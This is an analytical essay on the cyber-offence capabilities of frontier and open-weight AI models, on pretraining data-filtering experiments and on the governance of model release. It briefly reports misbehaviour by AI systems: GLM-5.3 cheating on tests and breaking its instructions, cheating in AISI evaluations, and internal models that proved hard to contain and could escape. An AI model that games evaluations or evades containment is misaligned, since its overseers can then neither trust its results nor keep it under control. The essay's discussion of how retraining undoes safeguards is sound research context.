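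OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested soon afterwards, also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest exercises in the Institute's collection. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once the Institute lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

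Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's similar scores to accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Those scores are also good evidence for the view that AI's destructive potential comes from the technology, because two rival companies made the same unusual jump in the same month, too close together for either to have copied the other's finished model.

By August the two companies' models were also close in their ability to build complete attacks. In figures published by the Chinese developer Z.ai, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 per cent. On ExploitGym with a six-hour limit, OpenAI's model led by 293 tasks to 247.

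AISI also tracks the pace of progress. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then finds the length of exercise at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

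The research organisation METR measured a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks is similar, as we would expect if hacking skill comes largely from programming skill. Leaving any single model out of AISI's data keeps its estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one release produced the trend.

These estimates are rough because human experts have completed only a little over a third of the exercises under timed conditions, and only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. A smooth curve doesn't show that progress would continue regardless of what people chose. Companies have been multiplying their spending on training, and progress might slow if they stopped increasing it.

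### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI are both rich, well-staffed companies in San Francisco, so open-weight models, most of them from smaller Chinese companies, are a stronger test of whether the capability depends on who builds it. Open-weight models also matter more for safety, because their developers can't monitor who uses them or how.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed ones. The Institute used 70 exercises: 18 for people with some technical background, 25 for security apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model attempted every exercise five times. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. V4-Pro,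 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The Institute concluded from these results that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the network than a lag of 4 to 7 months would suggest. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model when it was released.

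AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the exercises because it has only a few such networks. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

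Open models may trail the leading closed models by fewer months without the gap in skill shrinking, because the leaders may be improving faster. If the length of task the leading models could handle doubled every 8 months in 2025, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant they could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the open models could. If it now doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, a slightly larger gap. But if 4.7 months was the right figure all along, the earlier gap was 2.4 to 4.4 times, and the open models have caught up somewhat. For people repairing software, the lag in months matters more, since that is the time they have before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

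Within weeks, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and later made available for download. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the leading American models, although it completed the simulated network once. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code, which the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

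| Model | Developer and release | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3's average result matched that of a model five months older, but its one success put it three months behind Mythos Preview. The test network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences, so neither comparison measures how any of these models would fare against a company that was monitoring its network.

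### The forecast of wide availability

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. The first serious candidate appeared in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. By October anyone could download them.

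Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos depends on the test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists a score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, just above the 83.8 per cent of the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at building attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5.

Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic's forecast was about, is the fairer comparison. According to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, barely above GLM-5.3. The gap is wider on ExploitGym, where Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, while Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898. Different testers produced these figures under slightly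 different rules.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has no doubt that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) mentions that Epoch AI used the model to find a flaw in Firefox and turn it into a working attack. The security company Irregular is more reserved. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the company had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models. On this evidence, the forecast has come true early for finding flaws and has nearly come true for exploiting them.

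Some of these scores may overstate the models' abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model breaking its instructions in other tests by Irregular. AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

Two tests reported in November also put open models close to closed ones. The testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks, and Mediafax reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder network, which required moving from one company's systems into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. In the other test, the Israeli security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of its practice web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability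 Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security ran every model inside the firm's own attack software, so the results reflect that combination more than the models alone.

Meanwhile, the leading models have also improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on its hardest realistic tasks, which involve real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the original test can no longer separate the best models, but only 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Before release, OpenAI said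 it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, at which a model can attack many well-defended systems without human help. So the models that anyone can download keep getting more capable, but there is always a stronger restricted model some months ahead of them.

### How independent the developers are

Ogburn and Thomas counted inventions that people had made without knowing of each other's work, but AI developers are much less independent than that. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all contributed to ExploitGym. Developers also adopt methods that their rivals publish. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical paper on an earlier Z.ai model, describes adopting a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Most of the developers also want the same chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier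 US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia processors subject to American export controls.

A developer can also learn from a rival's model by distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable, a publicly available Anthropic model. If he is right, some of Kimi K3's skill came from Fable, and K3's arrival three months after Mythos Preview is weak evidence that Moonshot would have reached that level of skill on its own.

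The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly on cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see plenty of ordinary programming but almost no examples of attacks. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on its own model would also have limited what a Chinese model can do. This is a hypothesis, since nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 was trained on.

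Distillation can't fully account for the capabilities of Chinese models. The White House said in April that copied models don't reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3 has since beaten the American models on CyberGym, and a model usually can't surpass another by copying it.

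Because developers learn from one another, the lag of 4 to 7 months is only the time it takes to follow a leader who has already shown that something works, and perhaps supplied some of the lessons. Nobody has measured how long the followers would take without a leader. If Anthropic alone had stopped in 2025, GPT-5.5 would probably have appeared at about the same time. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped, Z.ai and Moonshot would have had no leaders to learn from and could have taken much longer to reach the same capabilities. The test results are therefore strong evidence that no single company is necessary, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a decision that covers the whole industry, such as a treaty or a national project that absorbed every American laboratory.

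### What developers choose to train

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists "emergent cyber capability" among the model's improvements and says the skill grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. This sounds similar to Mythos Preview, but Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments.

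Both accounts can be true, because GLM-5.3 also became much better at ordinary programming, and some of that would carry over. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in about two months. The gains came from post-training, since GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. A developer that can improve a dangerous skill this much without building a bigger model has real influence over when that skill appears.

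Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 also suggests that skill at attacks does not simply follow from skill at coding. Z.ai reports almost identical scores for the two models on several programming tests, including DeepSWE, where Kimi K3 scored 67.5 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Practice on security tasks is the obvious explanation, though the two companies' training must differ in many other ways.

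How far developers lag behind the frontier also varies by field. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American estimate of DeepSeek's overall lag, while AISI estimated from 70 exercises that V4-Pro was only five months behind in cyber skills. The difference may be partly due to the two institutes' different methods. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had improved only modestly on an older DeepSeek model and was weak in cyber and mathematics.

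The uneven results fit the view that both the technology and the project matter. General progress seems to give every strong model some ability to attack computers, and a company that deliberately trains the skill gets more of it, sooner. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, general progress alone can have a large effect.

### Whether biology follows the same pattern

AISI warned that its July figures cover only cyber skills and should not be used to draw conclusions about anything else. There is good reason to expect biology to differ. A computer can check within seconds whether a model's attack on a practice system worked, so a developer can train the model on thousands of attempts in a day. Checking advice about a pathogen may take weeks in a laboratory, and the work depends on the kind of hands-on skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in weapons designers. Testers therefore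 rely mostly on written questions and on trials with human volunteers, which are slower to run and harder to repeat for every new model from every developer.

Skill at programming could give an AI model capabilities in biology. Scientists use specialised AI tools, such as models of proteins, and the makers of a risky tool may restrict who can use it. That restriction protects less if a general coding model can rebuild the tool from its published description. In October 2026 the Institute tested whether leading coding agents could do this, using biological tools that researchers had already published. Any developer whose model succeeded would have gained a biological capability by improving the model's programming, and the makers' restrictions would no longer determine who had it.

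## Experiments that change what a model learns

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of Z.ai's security exercises. Researchers get a clearer answer by training the same model several times from scratch and changing only the text it learns from. If one version lacks an ability that another has, the builder's choice of text caused the difference. Researchers have run such experiments on biology, medicine and viral proteins. For hacking, there is only looser evidence from Anthropic's commercial models.

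### Leaving knowledge out

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and picks up some knowledge of every subject in it, including any material on pathogens. Developers usually deal with dangerous subjects later, in post-training, by training the model to refuse certain requests.

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A cleverly worded request can get past it, and anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which alters a finished model to scramble how it processes a subject. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the parameters, were enough to undo the existing methods. Even when they trained a similarly protected model on ordinary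 encyclopedia text, the protection soon wore off.

Data filtering removes a subject from the pretraining text, so the finished model has little hidden knowledge of it to recover. Someone who wants the model to have a related ability has to teach it, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and Casper's team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep models from learning dual-use biology, which serves medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched for terms from a list that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive topics. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which let through more than 90 per cent of the text. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document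 was about dual-use biology. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One learned from unfiltered text. Another learned only from text that passed the word list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of pretraining. For a third, the team added the classifier in the last part of training, where the text included more science, and this roughly halved the number of documents removed there.

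A model can score 46 per cent on the public set of biology questions the team started from by always picking the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension held up.

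The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Adding false biology to the training text did not help further, though the team had expected it to, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

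O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands. A later estimate put the computing cost of one such run at about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. Making the public question set and its documents cost more than 200,000 dollars, and genuinely dangerous material would need scarcer expertise. Nobody has measured how much that would slow a determined group.

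### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. A believer in the technology view might have expected the opposite, because a more capable model could work out the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

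Researchers removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. If a news story about a war contains two sentences on the spread of a disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story, while a token filter can remove only those two sentences.

The researchers measured the effect by asking how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model when tokens were removed, and about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. With both methods, the effect grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Those trained with token removal were also easier to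 train to refuse medical questions.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in a user's request. Even a small rise in the share of wrongly labelled tokens also made their filter much less effective. The trend supports filtering only up to the sizes tested, and frontier models are far larger.

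In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) looked for the same trend in models trained on biological data. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Some developers already leave viral proteins out of the training data. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

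As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. A filtered model improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. Most of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and filtering made almost no difference for some other viral families.

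Retraining on the filtered-out proteins restored the lost performance even in the largest model, for less than 80 dollars of computing, not counting the work of finding and preparing the data. Extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of the original gap in predicting viral mutations, although the unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead. General progress in a field can therefore restore part of what a developer leaves out. The tests measured skill at prediction, and the researchers did not try to estimate the risk of harm from it.

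The computing needed to undo the filter rose with model size, from at most 4.6 units for the second-largest model to at least 14 for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But they trained each model only once, and experiments with language models give less reason for hope.

### Training against a subject

Filtering controls which text a model trains on but gives it no signal about how to handle the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added such a signal in *DETER*. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model had about a billion parameters.

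They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the numbers of tokens this took at the two ends of their range:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
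| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression raised the amount of text needed for relearning about threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. It did little harm to general ability and somewhat more to ability in biology. Without suppression, the amount needed to undo document filtering didn't rise with model size, so a larger filtered model may have more to relearn but need no more text to do so.

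Even the best figure is only about 0.01 per cent of the text in the model's pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining beyond that point, the suppressed models eventually did no worse on medical questions than models with token filtering. The figures are far below the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, mainly because Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical prose, whereas O'Brien's team tested whether it could answer specialised questions, so the comparisons within each study are more informative than the totals.

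Still, a builder's effort made a large difference in these experiments. Although the models had the same design and nearly the same general ability, one needed twenty times as much retraining as another to recover its medical knowledge.

### Supplying the missing knowledge at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

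A model adds little when someone needs a single fact, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. An AI agent can add more, because it can search for many papers, compare them and plan the next step. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about what it had just read, which gives a company's monitoring systems more to catch. This helps only while the company runs the model, because nobody monitors a copy on a stranger's computer.

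Removing rude and hateful text from pretraining data has sometimes produced models that were easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering is well suited to removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but does little to change general tendencies.

Hacking fits neither description well. A filter could remove articles on how to break into computers, but models also learn the skill from ordinary code, and a developer that removed the code could not sell a programming assistant. None of these studies tried to filter out hacking skill.

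### Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic has tried to hold back hacking skill in models it sells. It announced Claude Opus 4.7 a week after it decided to restrict Mythos Preview. The new model's cyber skills were weaker, and Anthropic wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower them while other skills kept improving, but it didn't say how it did this.

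The results are consistent with a modest success. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but scored slightly lower on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws (73.1 per cent, down from 73.8). The blogger thezvi also judged the two models' cyber ability to be similar in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The drop could be due to chance, though, and Anthropic did not publish a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment for comparison.

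Later models in the series improved quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5, released in July, as it had from Opus 4.8, and that cyber skills rose anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 claims more narrowly that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic said the same of its smaller Sonnet 5. Omitting such training is a much weaker step than filtering the pretraining text, because a developer can skip security exercises and still leave every security manual in that text.

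The table gives scores that Anthropic measured itself, with safeguards off. In the Firefox test, the model has to produce a working attack on an old version of the browser's code engine, with some browser protections missing. In the last test, which has about 830 starting points, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and use it to take control of the program.

| Model | ExploitBench, average out of 16 abilities | Firefox, working attacks | Open-source software, full control |
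|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3.66 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.45 | 8.8% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 9.90 | 70.8% | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 52.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 88.4% | 13 |

Within about three months, a model without deliberate security training had roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though not on the other two tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it similar to both Mythos models at attacking simulated company networks. It took over one of these networks, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts. These results are good evidence for the technology view and agree with Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview got its skills.

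Opus 5 was still weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In the open-source test, it found a flaw at 79.4 per cent of the starting points, almost the same as Mythos 5 at 80 per cent, but it took full control at only 4, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this gap as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive training.

That may be right, but the scores aren't enough to establish it. Mythos 5 may be the stronger model. GLM-5.3 has the same gap, even though Z.ai trained it on security tasks, so exploiting a flaw may be the harder skill, which models reach later whatever their developers intend. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 5 with security exercises and compare the two.

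In practice, Anthropic relies much more on blocking requests than on limiting what its models learn. Opus 4.8's CyberGym score fell from 78.8 to 1.0 per cent with its safeguards on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use. Such blocking depends on the company keeping the model's parameters private, so developers of open-weight models can't rely on it.

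### When the next developer doesn't filter

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams neglect safety because precautions slow them down. Filtering biology out of the training data hardly slows anyone, since it takes less than 1 per cent of the computing and leaves general ability intact. Hacking skill, however, overlaps with the programming ability that customers pay for. Pressure from rivals therefore gives a developer little reason to skip a biology filter, but a strong reason to keep improving a model's coding, which can also make it better at hacking.

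But one developer's filter doesn't protect people from another developer's model. If five companies remove dangerous biology from their training data and a sixth releases an equally capable, unfiltered open-weight model, a person looking for help can use the sixth company's model. Outsiders also can't easily tell who has filtered well. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked the result.

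A developer can also undo its own filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, because a developer could add the missing subject back without training from scratch. This makes filtering easier to adopt, since the developer keeps the capability. But a government with access to the developer's training text and computers could have the complete version whenever it wanted.

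Restricting access to the data would affect every developer at once. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence that this could work, because their models mostly needed examples from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well and learned little about it from other families. The restriction would be most effective for data that laboratories have not yet published, since the protein sequences in the study were already public.

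## Who decides on release, secrecy and military use

Claude Opus 5 became good at hacking even though Anthropic left out the security exercises. Companies have therefore mostly tried to limit the damage by choosing who may use a finished model. During 2026 the US government claimed a growing role in those choices. It is usually possible to work out who made each decision and under what pressure, but harder to establish what another builder would have done. Competitors' conduct and the record of older government programmes give some idea.

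### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026 under a programme called Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported the company's reasoning on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic thought software makers needed time to prepare.

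According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla used the time to repair 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Some 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, found more than 10,000 serious flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

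Anthropic seems to have decided this largely alone. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes a briefing for congressional staff in late April, one of the first of its kind. By then the partners had had the model for three weeks. OpenAI soon did much the same, limiting GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners. It also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, because of worries about biological weapons. Since two rivals adopted similar policies within weeks, the caution probably doesn't depend on the scruples of one company. Both sell to large companies whose software was at risk, so both had a business reason for caution as well as a moral one.

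Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. A smaller company trying to win users from richer rivals has less to gain from a long delay.

An intelligence agency would have had a reason to keep the flaws secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, for which it needs unrepaired flaws. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Criminals and North Korean hackers then used the stolen tool in attacks around the world. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure doesn't cover how long it used them first. If the NSA had built Mythos, Mozilla would probably still have learned of many of those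 271 flaws, but later, and perhaps not of the ones most useful to the agency.

One odd effect of private control has been that a company's partner programme determined which tools a spy agency's staff could use. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026) in June, the NSA's red teams, who test defences by attacking them, had lost the use of Mythos because their permission came through the programme, Glasswing.

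### Selling the models, or keeping them inside

Companies that restrict a model still have to make money. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported at the start of September that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack. At first, only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

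A national project would have no such investors, and it probably wouldn't have released Astra to the public in any form. That would have kept the model from criminals, but also from small firms and hospitals that could have used it for ordinary work or to check their own systems.

In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and had found them hard to contain in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

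Anthropic is right about that, because a model can escape control from a company's own computers. A firm that uses its best model only for itself also begins to resemble the secret project that critics of nationalisation fear, because a few people have a capability that others lack, and no customer or outside tester can see how the model behaves. Outsiders can't tell how well founded the employees' fears are, because they can't examine the systems.

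### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was renegotiating a contract with Anthropic and wanted the company to drop some of its limits on how customers may use its models, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the company refused to let its products be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the talks broke down.

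On 27 February and 3 March President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage what they sell. They told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. This account comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin calls the government's record justifying these steps "slim".

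The government had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the designation under the first statute. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it under the second, but agreed that the case needed a speedy decision (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). In her final ruling in August, Lin found that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

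After Anthropic won its main case in California, Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation may have survived because of the second statute.

Anthropic could refuse certain uses because it owned the model, and it could challenge the punishment because it was a separate company with a right to sue. It couldn't stop the Pentagon from getting the same thing elsewhere. Semafor noted of the March ruling that the department was free to hire other contractors. Glover's question about the scientist who turns down weapons work applies to companies too, and the answer depends on how good the substitutes are and whether they have limits of their own. If every leading developer refused to supply fully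 autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to build its own model or accept the limit. If one agreed, Anthropic's refusal would have done little more than delay the armed forces.

In a national project, the refusal would have been an employee's objection to a superior. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. In July 1945, seventy scientists at its Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had first refused published terms of surrender. They sent it up the chain of command, but it never reached him, and officials kept it secret for years.

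That comparison favours private builders on use, but Anthropic chose its two limits itself, and another company might choose worse ones or none. Aschenbrenner's complaint that unelected executives shouldn't set military policy applies even when their choices are good. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that binds every supplier and any national project.

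### Review before release

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar one on 2 June. R&D World reports that the government's time to look at a model had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

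Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a procedure that is voluntary for developers. Federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government to assess whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will try it next. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), stresses that the order disclaims any intention to create a compulsory licence or permit.

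Formally, the companies still decide, but several accounts of later events describe a much stronger government role. CNBC reported that the government had temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, and that Anthropic got them back on the market after weeks of negotiation, according to a summary on the Greek site Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. OpenAI said it would give its new models only to trusted partners, in response to government requests. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, and told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies chose the timing.

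VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He describes the NSA's scrutiny as something like "a secret regulatory regime", but doesn't identify the models or say what the agency objected to. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. They can be reconciled with the official denial, because a company can feel obliged to comply without a legal order, and in March Anthropic had seen what could happen to a supplier that refused the government.

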